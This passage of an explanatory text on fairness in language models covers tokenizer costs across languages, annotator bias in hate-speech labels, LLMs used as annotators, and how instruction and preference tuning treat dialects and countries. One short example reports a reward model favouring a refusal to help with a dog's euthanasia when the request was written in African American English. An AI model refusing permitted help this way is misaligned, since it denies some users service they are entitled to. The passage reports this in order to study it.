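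Serval compared seven tokenizers in use in 2026. French needed 31% to 58% more tokens than English. Hindi needed between 1.34 times as many tokens as English, with Google's Gemma 3, and 4.56 times as many, with Alibaba's Qwen3. The tokenizer from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used 5% fewer tokens for Chinese than for English. The tokenizer from Mistral, a French company, had the lowest ratio to English for French but the highest for Khmer, at 14.32.

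Premiums have two weaknesses as a measure. First, they compare a language only with English on the same tokenizer, so they cannot show which provider is cheapest. For example, the tokenizer of the fifth-generation Claude models has a moderate French premium of 1.45, but it used 84,000 tokens for an English text that took the other tokenizers 52,000 to 54,000. Second, a low token count can mean that the tokenizer has lost part of the text. *Inherited Weights* (2026) found that the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model, replaces up to half of a text in non-Latin scripts with a single token for "unknown".

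### Fifty-four tokenizers compared

A premium measures how many extra tokens a language needs, but a tokenizer can also affect how well the model learns a language. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers to measure this effect in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. The main models had 1.27 billion weights and trained on 9.2 billion tokens. Their training text was 37% English, 33% in 30 other languages and the rest mathematics and code. Only the tokenizer changed from one model to the next.

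The average loss per token is no use for such a comparison, because short tokens are easier to predict than long ones. Meister and colleagues used bits per byte instead. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th token of a text, the score is

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\sum_i \log_2 p_i}{\text{number of bytes in the text}}.$$

A lower score is better. The number of bytes is the same whichever tokenizer splits the text, but scores for different languages are harder to compare because the same content takes nearly three times as many bytes in Bengali as in Chinese.

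Changing the tokenizer affected every language more than chance variation between training runs did. No tokenizer was best for every language, and 16 of the 54 came first for at least one. For any two languages, only about seven in ten pairs of tokenizers ranked in the same order.

Languages with less training text were more sensitive to the choice of tokenizer. Meister and colleagues ranked the languages by their share of the model's text and by how much their scores varied across tokenizers. The correlation between the two rankings was $\rho = -0.52$, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which do not put spaces between words, it was −0.69. The amount of text may not be the only reason, because many of the languages with less text also use non-Latin scripts, and Meister and colleagues could not separate the two effects with only 31 languages.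 Scores for languages with less text also varied more between training runs with the same tokenizer.

Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's sample made prediction worse in all 31 languages. Building the tokenizer from English text alone did the most harm of any single change in the study, raising the average score by 0.039 bits per byte. When the researchers expanded the sample from the six largest languages to all 31, prediction improved in 30 of them and hardly changed in English. The tokenizer with the best overall average also did well in the ten smallest languages, ranking 11th or higher for each.

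### Why a larger share made prediction worse

Meister and colleagues tried two ways of giving small languages a larger share of the text used to build the tokenizer, and both made prediction worse. This is unexpected, because small languages are at a disadvantage when that text includes too little of them.

In five comparisons, the researchers gave all 30 non-English languages equal shares of the tokenizer's sample instead of shares proportional to the available text. The average score of the 15 languages with the least text got worse every time, by 0.003 to 0.018 bits per byte. The researchers then reversed the shares, so that the languages with the least text for the model got the largest shares of the tokenizer's sample. Tamil received the largest share, and the new tokenizer needed 62% fewer tokens per Tamil word. But Tamil's score worsened by 0.267 bits per byte, more than any other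 language's.

One possible explanation is that longer tokens left fewer Tamil tokens to train on. When the researchers added enough Tamil text to make up for this, a rise of 0.181 remained. The models had also gone through their text two to three times, and this repetition mattered more. When all the text was fresh, Tamil's rise fell to 0.139, and small languages as a group no longer lost more than large ones.

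Meister and colleagues suspect that the model overfits the new tokens. An ordinary tokenizer splits a Tamil word into short pieces that also occur in many other words, so the model trains on each piece many times and in many contexts. A tokenizer with more Tamil vocabulary turns the word into one or two long tokens, which occur in fewer contexts. If those few contexts recur during training, the model may memorise them instead of learning how the word is used.

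The evidence for this is incomplete. Tokens that were rare in training accounted for at most 14% of Tamil's rise. Even tokens identical in both vocabularies, and about equally common in training, became harder to predict. The larger Tamil vocabulary made the whole language harder for the model, but the study does not establish why.

The result may not apply to commercial models. The training text contained only about 17 megabytes of Tamil, roughly the size of a few dozen books, and a model with far more text could probably learn the longer tokens. The study used only one vocabulary size, about 128,000 tokens, and only one training run for most tokenizers. It mainly measured prediction rather than performance on tasks, and it did not count the benefit to users, who would pay much less per Tamil message with the reversed shares. A developer with little Tamil text may have to choose between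 a cheaper service and a better one.

For such a developer, proportional shares are a sensible starting point, as long as the sample covers every language the model will train on. Including other languages can do harm. When Meister and colleagues drew the sample from a much wider pool of languages, prediction got worse on average for languages that were in the tokenizer's sample but not in the model's training text.

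Developers can compare tokenizers without training a model with each one. The researchers took nine measurements of each tokenizer, such as tokens per word and how often a token boundary falls inside a character. When they used separate measurements for each language, they could correctly predict 89% of the time which of two tokenizers would give the better average score, compared with 74% when they used one overall value for each measurement.

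### Merging for the worst-served language

*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) changes the BPE merging rule instead of the sample. Before each merge, the procedure compares translations of the same sentences to find the language that currently needs the most tokens, then merges the most frequent pair in that language. This applies the worst-group idea from group DRO to the vocabulary.

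In the invented example, "mbwa" starts with four tokens and "dog" with three, so the first merge is "mb". After five merges, "dog" and "mbwa" are each a single token, and "newt" is still four tokens.

The method reduced inequality in token counts across 30 languages by 89%. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens, fell from 0.064 to 0.007. The total number of tokens hardly changed. Models with 3 billion weights did about as well on 12 benchmarks with this method's tokenizers as with ordinary ones.

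That last result is weaker than it sounds. The models used a hybrid version, in which the first half of the merges follow the ordinary rule, so the benchmarks did not test the pure method. Scores in some languages were also close to chance. In Tamil the ordinary model got 31.3%, when guessing would give 31.25%, so the test could not have shown much damage from the hybrid.

The 54-tokenizer study, which shares two researchers with this one, included a more sensitive test. Switching from ordinary to parity-aware merging worsened the average score by 0.020 bits per byte, about half as much as using an English-only sample did. In a separate comparison, a hybrid version scored 0.008 better than the pure one. Parity-aware merging is therefore a good way to equalise prices, but it may reduce quality somewhat, and the hybrid is probably the safer choice.

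### Other encodings and models that read bytes

Developers can also replace UTF-8. *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025) describes an encoding based on each character's script, and finds that forbidding merges across parts of characters nearly always shortens the text. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) encodes some characters in UTF-16, another standard encoding. Characters that take three bytes in UTF-8 take two in UTF-16, so text made up of them shrinks by a third before any merging.

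Encoding text more compactly does not necessarily improve a model. In *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?*, Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026) compared 16 encodings in small single-language models that did no merging. More compact encodings clearly improved results in Chinese and Korean but made little difference in Tamil and Georgian, even when one encoding was about seven or eight times as compact as another. The researchers suggest that compactness helps when single characters carry a lot of meaning. A more compact encoding for Tamil would therefore mainly save money. It also did not harm the Tamil models in this study, which trained on roughly 900 times as much Tamil as those of Meister and colleagues.

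Some models have no learned vocabulary and read bytes directly. This removes the bias from merges but not the bias from the byte encoding. For the byte-level model ByT5, Petrov and colleagues measured premiums relative to English of 0.93 for Chinese, 1.60 for Arabic and 3.94 for Shan. Shan's premium is far lower than its 15.05 with GPT-4, partly because English takes many more units when every letter counts separately. *Between words and characters* (2021) argues that reading bytes is just another fixed tokenizer, designed to store text, with no linguistic aim. Newer designs group bytes inside the model to save computation, and Shani and colleagues conclude that they reduce the differences between scripts without removing them.

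All these remedies work best before pretraining. Serval added 24,269 French tokens to the finished Qwen3 tokenizer, and the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43. The model would also have needed further training to learn the new tokens. A provider with a finished model can more easily lower the price per token in languages with high premiums. That makes the bill fairer, but speakers of those languages still get slower answers and a smaller usable context.

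## Choosing who labels the data

Pretraining needs only text, but many systems also learn from labels, which are judgements that people attach to examples. To build a hate speech filter, a developer collects posts, pays several annotators to rate each one, and combines their ratings into a single label, often by majority vote. Training adjusts the filter to match these labels. The developer usually tests the filter on labels from the same source, so the test can't reveal a prejudice that the annotators share.

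Whether a post is hateful depends partly on who is reading it, and written guidelines reduce the disagreement without eliminating it. This differs from labelling whether a photograph shows a waterbird, where an annotator can be plainly wrong. Santy and colleagues asked people to judge the act of telling a woman what to do. On average, women rated it as bad and men rated it as okay. A developer with mostly male annotators would record it as acceptable, and checking the labels for mistakes would not catch this.

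The annotators are often whoever is available. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 count in which 75% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, were in the United States and 16% were in India.

### Measuring whose judgements a dataset matches

Santy and colleagues asked volunteers to rate 300 descriptions of behaviour from Social Chemistry, a dataset about what is socially acceptable, and 300 statements from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset. They chose items likely to divide opinion. The volunteers took part through LabintheWild, a website where people join experiments to learn something about themselves. In return, they saw how their answers compared with those of AI systems and of people like them. In all, 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries gave 16,299 ratings.

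For each group, the researchers averaged the ratings of each item and compared the averages with the dataset's labels or a model's output. If $x_i$ is the group's average for item $i$ and $y_i$ is the label or output, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

It is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Delphi is a model built to judge behaviour, and Rewire and HateRoBERTa detect hate speech:

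| Labels or model | Native English speakers | Non-native | White | Asian | Black | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry labels | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Delphi | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4, behaviour | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Dynahate labels | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Perspective API | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
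| Rewire | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| HateRoBERTa | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, hate speech | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

Santy and colleagues concluded that datasets and models match Western, White, college-educated and younger people best. This conclusion fits the two datasets well. Dynahate's original annotators were mostly White, British and aged 18 to 29, so its labels match people like them.

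The summary is less accurate for the models. Perspective's scores correlated less with White volunteers' ratings than with those of the other three groups in the table, and the correlation hardly differed by native language. Delphi matched people from Baltic countries (0.72) better than people from English-speaking countries (0.61). All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

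### How far to trust the correlations

Some of the difference between groups comes from their size. When few people in a group rate an item, their average contains a lot of chance variation, which lowers the correlation even if the group agrees with the labels. Suppose each item has $n$ ratings from a group, and $c$ measures how consistently the group's members rate the same item, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Then, approximately,

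$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{nc}{1+(n-1)c}}.$$

People who had lived longer in English-speaking countries than anywhere else gave 8,289 ratings of the Social Chemistry items, or about 28 per item. People from Latin America gave 281, fewer than one per item. The first group's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the labels and a reported consistency of 0.51. For the Latin American group, the figures were 0.45 and 0.33. With one Latin American rating per item, the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.44 even if that group agrees with the labels as much as the first group does. The study therefore provides no evidence that people from Latin America agree with the labels less.

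Small groups can also get misleadingly high figures. The highest correlation with Dynahate for any region was 0.77, for people living in West and South Asia, but it is based on only 21 ratings.

The language gap is better supported because non-native speakers gave thousands of ratings. The same correction for chance variation raises the Social Chemistry figures from 0.76 and 0.62 to about 0.77 and 0.68, and the Dynahate figures from 0.70 and 0.46 to about 0.74 and 0.62. This narrows the gap by about a third on Social Chemistry and about half on Dynahate.

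Even if a filter's scores really do correlate better with one group's ratings, the filter may not serve that group better. Correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so a filter could correlate perfectly with a group's ratings and still remove far more posts than the group wants. Non-native speakers may also disagree with a label because they missed an English idiom, and a filter that copied those ratings would not serve them better. Perspective's scores correlate almost equally with the ratings of native and non-native speakers, but not strongly with either.

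*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with two newer models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are now also out of date. It used about 220,000 ratings from five datasets, including the hate speech ratings from LabintheWild. The only difference by race or gender that held in all five was that the models matched Black annotators less well than White ones. Differences between men and women, and between Hispanic and White annotators, changed direction from one dataset to another.

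Race, gender and the choice of dataset together explained very little of whether a model and an annotator gave the same rating (pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power). The pseudo-$R^2$ rose to 0.213 when the researchers added the rating itself, how much annotators disagreed about the post, how readily each annotator took offence, and how closely each one agreed with others of the same race and gender. After this adjustment, Black annotators still had about 11% lower odds than White annotators of giving the same rating as the model. The analysis used individual ratings instead of group averages, so the small number of Black annotators would make the estimate less certain but would not by itself create a gap.

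### Dialect and toxicity labels

Annotators can mistake a community's ordinary speech for abuse. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one with about 25,000 and the other with about 100,000. A classifier estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. That probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the first set (0.42) and with the label "abusive" in the second (0.35).

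The researchers then trained a detector on each set. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first detector classified 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second detector's false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5% respectively. Overall accuracy would have hidden this problem, because the first detector agreed with the labels on 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. Its accuracy was higher on African American English because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive and the detector tended to predict that label.

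Annotators are probably not the only cause of the bias. The tweets in the first set came from a search for terms listed in a hate speech database. Such a search would also find harmless tweets containing slurs that a community has reclaimed. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) adds that a model can learn and exaggerate an accidental link between dialect and abuse even when every label is correct. It proposes training the detector to ignore signs of dialect.

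To test whether context would change the labels, Sap and colleagues had three groups of new annotators rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was prompted to consider the writer's likely race. Without context, 42.5% of the ratings of African American English tweets marked them as offensive to someone. That share fell to 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the prompt about race. When annotators judged whether a tweet offended them personally, only the prompt about race made a significant difference.

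This intervention takes little effort, but lower ratings aren't necessarily better. Three-quarters of the annotators were White, and some may have lowered their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, warns that information about the writer can also reinforce annotators' prejudices. The experiment examined only the labels, so it doesn't show how much fairer a detector trained on them would be.

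Researchers have repeatedly found that abuse classifiers are biased against African American English. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all five predicted abuse more often in the dialect. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model, and found that its average toxicity score for text in the dialect was 1.8 times its average for standard American English.

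Language models have not solved the problem either. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight of them on 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. Members of those communities had judged whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory. The models' agreement with these judgements, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all the posts. For the slur against Black people, no model scored above 0.04. WildGuard, a model built for moderation, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

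That comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the human annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the community, while moderation models such as WildGuard received only the post. WildGuard's designers also meant it for conversations with chatbots. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But a real filter usually has no information about who wrote a post either, and better labels can't supply it.

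Giving models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved some and made others worse. When the researchers told ShieldGemma, another moderation model, that reclaimed language was allowed, it became more lenient towards both kinds of post, so it recognised more reclaimed uses but was also more likely to miss real abuse.

### Whom to recruit

The evidence for having Black annotators label posts in African American English, an obvious remedy, is weaker than one might expect. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts, five of which were in the dialect and contained no swearing or racism. Black and White annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these five.

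Annotators' attitudes mattered more than their race. In a second experiment with 571 posts, conservative annotators rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find posts hostile to Black people less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. The difference by race was much smaller, with Black annotators giving those posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and White annotators 3.59.

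The first experiment could have missed a modest difference, because only about 80 of the 641 annotators were Black and it used only five posts. Still, a developer who balances annotators by race but ignores their beliefs may get much the same labels as before. Asking about beliefs needn't take long, since the second experiment used one question for each attitude.

The choice of annotators also depends on what the labels are for. If a filter serves one site with a known audience, the developer can recruit from that audience. If it has to distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack, members of the community the slur targets are better placed to judge than a general crowd. Recruiting them takes more time and money, and for small communities it may be impossible to find enough. Community members won't all agree either, which is why the dataset that Chance and Chang used keeps every annotator's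 answer.

### Combining labels that disagree

Labelling data by majority vote can hide a group's view even when the developer recruits annotators carefully. In a hypothetical example, a group makes up 20% of the available annotators, and a post offends 90% of that group and 30% of everyone else, or 42% of the whole pool. If the developer picks five annotators at random, the majority will call the post offensive about 35% of the time. With 101 annotators, that falls to about 5%. Adding annotators makes the label a more reliable measure of the whole pool's majority opinion, but also makes it more likely to contradict what most of the group thinks.

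Majority votes discard a lot of information in real datasets too. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) examined four content moderation datasets and found that annotators disagreed with the majority in 26% to 47% of cases, depending on the dataset. The datasets use four- or five-point scales, so some of these disagreements may be small.

An average keeps more information than a majority vote but still hides how opinions are distributed. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of an angry comment about men who make laws about women's bodies. Four men and four women rated its offensiveness on a five-point scale. The men each chose the second or third point, while two women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups had the same average, although the women disagreed far more.

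Developers can instead keep every rating, along with what annotators are willing to disclose about themselves, and train a model to predict the spread of answers or each group's answer. Santy and colleagues recommend keeping the ratings separate, and the 2021 study of annotators' attitudes recommends modelling the variation. In the invented example, such a model could predict that 90% of the group would object. A platform might then remove posts that offend most of the people they target, whatever the general public thinks.

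Estimating every group's judgements reliably takes several annotators from each group, and so many more ratings. Collecting data on race or religion also creates a privacy risk. And a group's average can be a poor guide to its members' judgements. Occhipinti and colleagues cite research in which annotators' own past ratings or values predicted their judgements better than demographic traits did.

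Training a separate model for each group also divides the labelled data and leaves the smallest groups with the least. A single model that takes the group as an input can use everyone's ratings to learn what the groups have in common. Separate models make more sense when communities run their own forums and want different rules. On a shared platform, a post either stays up or comes down, so someone still has to decide which groups' predicted objections count.

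### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models to rate text because this is much cheaper than paying people to do it. They can use these labels to train or test other models, which spreads any bias in the first model's ratings.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue for using models to label data. They asked models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic, and collected or reused ratings from at least 50 annotators in each group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

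The explanation is statistical. If a fraction $p$ of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of $k$ yes-or-no ratings has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/k$. A model's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, and the variance is small because a model gives nearly the same answer each time. The model wins when

$$\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} < \frac{p(1-p)}{k}.$$

When a group is evenly split on a comment, an estimate of that split from four annotators is typically off by 25 percentage points. Matching four annotators is therefore a low standard for a model, though many datasets have only three to five annotators per item. Adding annotators reduces the error further, but asking the same model again hardly helps.

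The models' advantage also weakens for smaller groups. In a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, a model made larger errors as the researchers defined groups more narrowly, and larger errors for Black people than for White people. In the first dataset, human annotators predicted how men's and non-binary people's views differed better than most models did. Letting a model reason before answering sometimes made its estimates worse, because it began applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting how people would react.

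Occhipinti and colleagues tested a different use, in which a model gives its own rating or answers as a member of a group. They compared ratings from 23 open-weight models and 971 people of the offensiveness, politeness and intimacy of short English texts. For each text, they measured how much probability would have to move, and how far along the five-point scale, to turn the model's distribution of answers into a group's. When the models were given no instruction about identity, they matched White and college-educated annotators best. For instruction-tuned models, the average gap between White and Black annotators was equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one point. Some of this gap comes from the smaller number of Black annotators, but the order of the groups stayed the same when the researchers accounted for that.

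Telling a tuned model to answer as a Black annotator made its answers less like those of Black annotators, especially on offensiveness. The next table shows how far each group's average offensiveness rating differed from everyone's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how far the instruction moved the tuned models' ratings:

| Group | Actual difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
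| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone's, but the models rated texts as clearly more offensive when told to answer as a woman. The models appear to have followed a stereotype that women take offence more easily. In models without instruction tuning, the same instructions brought the ratings closer to those of every group, so the tuning is a likely source of the problem.

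These results are compatible with those of Amin and colleagues, who asked models to estimate a percentage rather than play a member of the group, and found the clearest advantage for large groups. A developer who needs a rough estimate of what women in general think can reasonably ask a model. For a minority's view of offensive language, the developer should pay people from that minority to rate it, or at least check the model's estimates against a sample of their ratings.

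A model's confidence is a poor guide to which posts need human annotators. Lai and colleagues tested four small models and found that when a model chose a rating no human had given, the larger ones were more confident in it than the smaller ones. All four models' ratings also differed systematically from those of annotators in sub-Saharan Africa, so a developer who sends only the uncertain cases to people could miss many posts that those annotators would rate differently.

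## Tuning the model on instructions and preferences

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant with far fewer examples than they used in pretraining, and they have much more control over those examples. They choose which requests to include, who writes the good answers and who judges which of two answers is better. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested models before and after each stage of tuning to see how tuning affects different users.

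The main results concern four chat models built on Llama 2 or Mistral, two base models with 7 billion weights each. All of these models are from 2023 and their scores are outdated, but how tuning changed the gaps between groups is still instructive.

### A guessing game in three Englishes

The first test used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word without saying certain words, and the other tries to guess it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Ryan and colleagues kept only the games that the human guesser won, cut each transcript just before the right answer, and asked the model for the word.

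Before tuning, Mistral guessed about 8% of the words in each variety and Llama 2 about 5%. The table shows how many percentage points two instruction-tuned versions of Mistral gained:

| Version | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Instruction tuning raised scores for every group but widened the gap between them, from about one point to as much as 17.1 points across the models. Indian players would still be better off with the tuned model than with the base model, but American players gained almost twice as much. Preference tuning, which came next, changed the scores much less, though in one model, Zephyr, it significantly raised the score for American English.

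Tuning may mostly have exposed a gap that already existed. If a base model fails more than nine times in ten in every variety, its scores can't differ much between varieties. Once it learns to play the game, any weakness in understanding Indian English that it acquired in pretraining becomes visible. The transcripts also come from different conversations, so some may be harder than others.

Tuning does not always help American English most. Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, gained 7.4 points in Indian English, 4.0 in American and 2.4 in Nigerian.

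### Accidental help for other languages

Ryan and colleagues found more encouraging results when they tested nine languages. Although the developers had tuned these models mainly for English, scores on a multiple-choice reading test rose significantly in most languages and fell significantly in none. On a second test, which required copying the answer to a question from a passage, Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine.

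The tuning data probably explains much of this. Tülu's developers meant to use English, but 13.1% of their examples were in other languages, mostly because they included conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English. A small share of other languages seems to have been enough to help, although English still gained the most from Tülu's tuning on the reading test.

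Bengali scores on the copying test fell with all four chat models, by 12.7% in Llama 2 Chat, 9.7% in Zephyr, 8.2% in Tülu and 0.8% in Starling. Tülu's data had only 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.32 million, or roughly 0.005%, and Zephyr's had none.

The shortage of examples probably isn't the whole explanation, because Tülu improved in Bengali on the reading test. That test requires only the letter of the right option, while the copying test requires a phrase in Bengali, which a model tuned almost entirely on English answers may be less likely to produce. Ryan and colleagues compared finished models that differ in many ways, so they could not isolate the effect of the language mix. Isolating it would require tuning the same model twice, with and without the non-English examples.

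### Whose opinions the model matches

The third comparison used 245 survey questions that pollsters had asked in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. On one of them, 86% of Jordanians but only 16% of Americans said that drinking alcohol is morally unacceptable. If a model gives option $i$ probability $p_i$ and a fraction $q_i$ of a country's respondents chose it, the similarity between them is

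$$S = 1-\frac12\sum_i\left(p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}\right), \qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}.$$

It is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no option in common.

Before tuning, Llama 2 matched American answers better than Jordanian ones by 0.3 points and better than Chinese ones by 1.4. In Llama 2 Chat, those gaps were 4.5 and 3.1 points. The base model matched Nigerian answers better than American ones by 2.5 points, but the chat model matched American answers better by 3.5. All the main models went from matching Nigerians better to matching Americans better, while their relative agreement with Germany and Australia hardly changed.

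American developers are probably not the only cause, because Yi and another Chinese model, Qwen, showed a broadly similar pattern. The shifts are also small, and they affect positionality more than quality of service. A model whose answers about alcohol match those of Americans can still help a Nigerian user write a letter, but the shifts matter more when that user asks for advice on a moral or political question.

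Ryan and colleagues then examined the reward model that Starling's developers had used for preference tuning. They took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it ranked the United States above every country except Morocco. Its ranking of the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll correlated at 0.93 with the ranking by American adults.

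The chat model did not pick up this preference. Its ranking of countries stayed close to that of the Mistral base model and had little in common with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions like these rarely came up during preference tuning, so the reward model could not influence the answers. A biased reward model is therefore a reason to test the finished model, but does not prove that the finished model shares the bias.

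### Who supplies the preferences

For three of the four main chat models, GPT-4 judged which answer was better. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human preferences, and Meta kept that data private. OpenAI had described the people who judged answers for InstructGPT, an earlier model, but Ryan and colleagues note that most human-written preference datasets since then lack such information.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) still found limited information about who annotates most reward datasets. A developer who reuses such a dataset usually can't find out whose preferences it contains, or how much the annotators disagreed before someone recorded a single preferred response.

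### Reward models and dialect

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rules to rewrite the requests and both answers in African American English, then checked how often each model still scored the better answer higher. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, so mistakes rose by nearly a fifth. The drop was statistically significant in 12 of the 17 models.

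One request was about where to euthanise a sick dog. For the standard version, a reward model gave a higher score to an answer that offered sympathy and suggested talking to a vet, but for the dialect version it gave a higher score to a refusal to help. Preference tuning with that reward model could make an assistant less useful to people who write in the dialect.

The reward models also gave lower scores to answers rewritten in African American English, perhaps partly because the rewriting sounds unnatural. Speakers had rated the naturalness of one set of the rewriting rules at only 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues used texts written by people, mostly tweets, nine models preferred the African American English version, six preferred the mainstream one, and two had no significant preference. This test also had a weakness, because the tweets were not answers to any request.

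*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found similarly mixed results in ten newer reward models. Each scored the same correct answer to a problem written once in standard American English and once in African American English. Eight had a significant preference, but its direction depended on the task. On average, the models favoured the standard version for problems about algorithms and the dialect version for logic and planning. All the effects were small.

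This result is weak evidence of what a model would learn from these rewards. A reward model learns by comparing answers to the same request, so its scores for two different requests need not be on the same scale. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test avoids this problem and is better evidence of unequal service, even though the dialect it uses is artificial.

### How tuning changes replies to dialect

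Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself on pairs of better and worse answers. The model learns to make the better answer more likely, relative to the worse one, than it was before this stage.

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten series of open models through each stage to find out whether tuning makes them adapt to how a user writes. For each request, they prepared two replies with the same content, one in standard American English ($y_s$) and one with features of another variety ($y_v$). They also had the request in both forms, $x_s$ and $x_v$. If $\Delta(x,y)$ is the change in the log probability per token of reply $y$ to request $x$ during a stage, the stage's bonus for matching the user is

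$$B_v = \big[\Delta(x_v,y_v)-\Delta(x_v,y_s)\big]-\big[\Delta(x_s,y_v)-\Delta(x_s,y_s)\big].$$

The second bracket removes any change in the variety's likelihood that doesn't depend on who is asking. A positive bonus means the stage favours the variety more when the user writes in it.

DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten series, after adjusting for reply length and how likely each reply was before DPO. The average difference was 0.020 per token, which changes the relative odds by a factor of about seven over a 100-token reply.

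Kou and colleagues could not establish that social prestige is the reason. British English differed from the standard in spelling, while the stigmatised varieties differed in grammar and vocabulary, and a model may treat these features differently. The size of the effect also depends on the analysis. Without the adjustment, one of the ten series showed the opposite pattern. Under the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effect was clear in only two.

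Users would hardly notice this selectivity, because tuning made replies more standard for everyone who wrote informally or in another variety. On a scale where 1 means that replies differ as much as the requests do, OLMo-2-7B's score for British spelling fell from 0.171 in the base version to 0.058 after DPO. Its score for African American English fell from 0.022 to near zero. The model could still use African American English when asked, producing the dialect's features at 57% of their rate in real text, compared with 0.9% by default.

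Replies in mainstream English do not necessarily serve dialect speakers worse. African American users in one study preferred a chatbot that answers in mainstream English, and Kou and colleagues cite research in which Black Americans wanted a choice. Understanding African American English is a more basic requirement for a chatbot than writing it.

Developers who want to offer the choice will find it hard to do so through preference data. Less than 1% of the requests in two public preference collections contained dialect. Kou and colleagues added pairs that reward matching the user's dialect, but these had no effect on new dialect features until they made up a third of the data. By then the model had also started to use dialect with people who wrote standard English.

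The researchers then added pairs that penalise using too much dialect or using it in the wrong place. In a model with 1 billion weights, this nearly eliminated unwanted dialect in replies to standard English. But the method passed only two of the five tests they had set in advance, and the model still used some dialect when people explicitly asked for standard English.

### The language in which a model reasons

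Recent models usually write out a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Developers train this ability largely on English examples, so a model may answer a Thai question in Thai after reasoning about it in English. A user who doesn't read English then can't check the steps.

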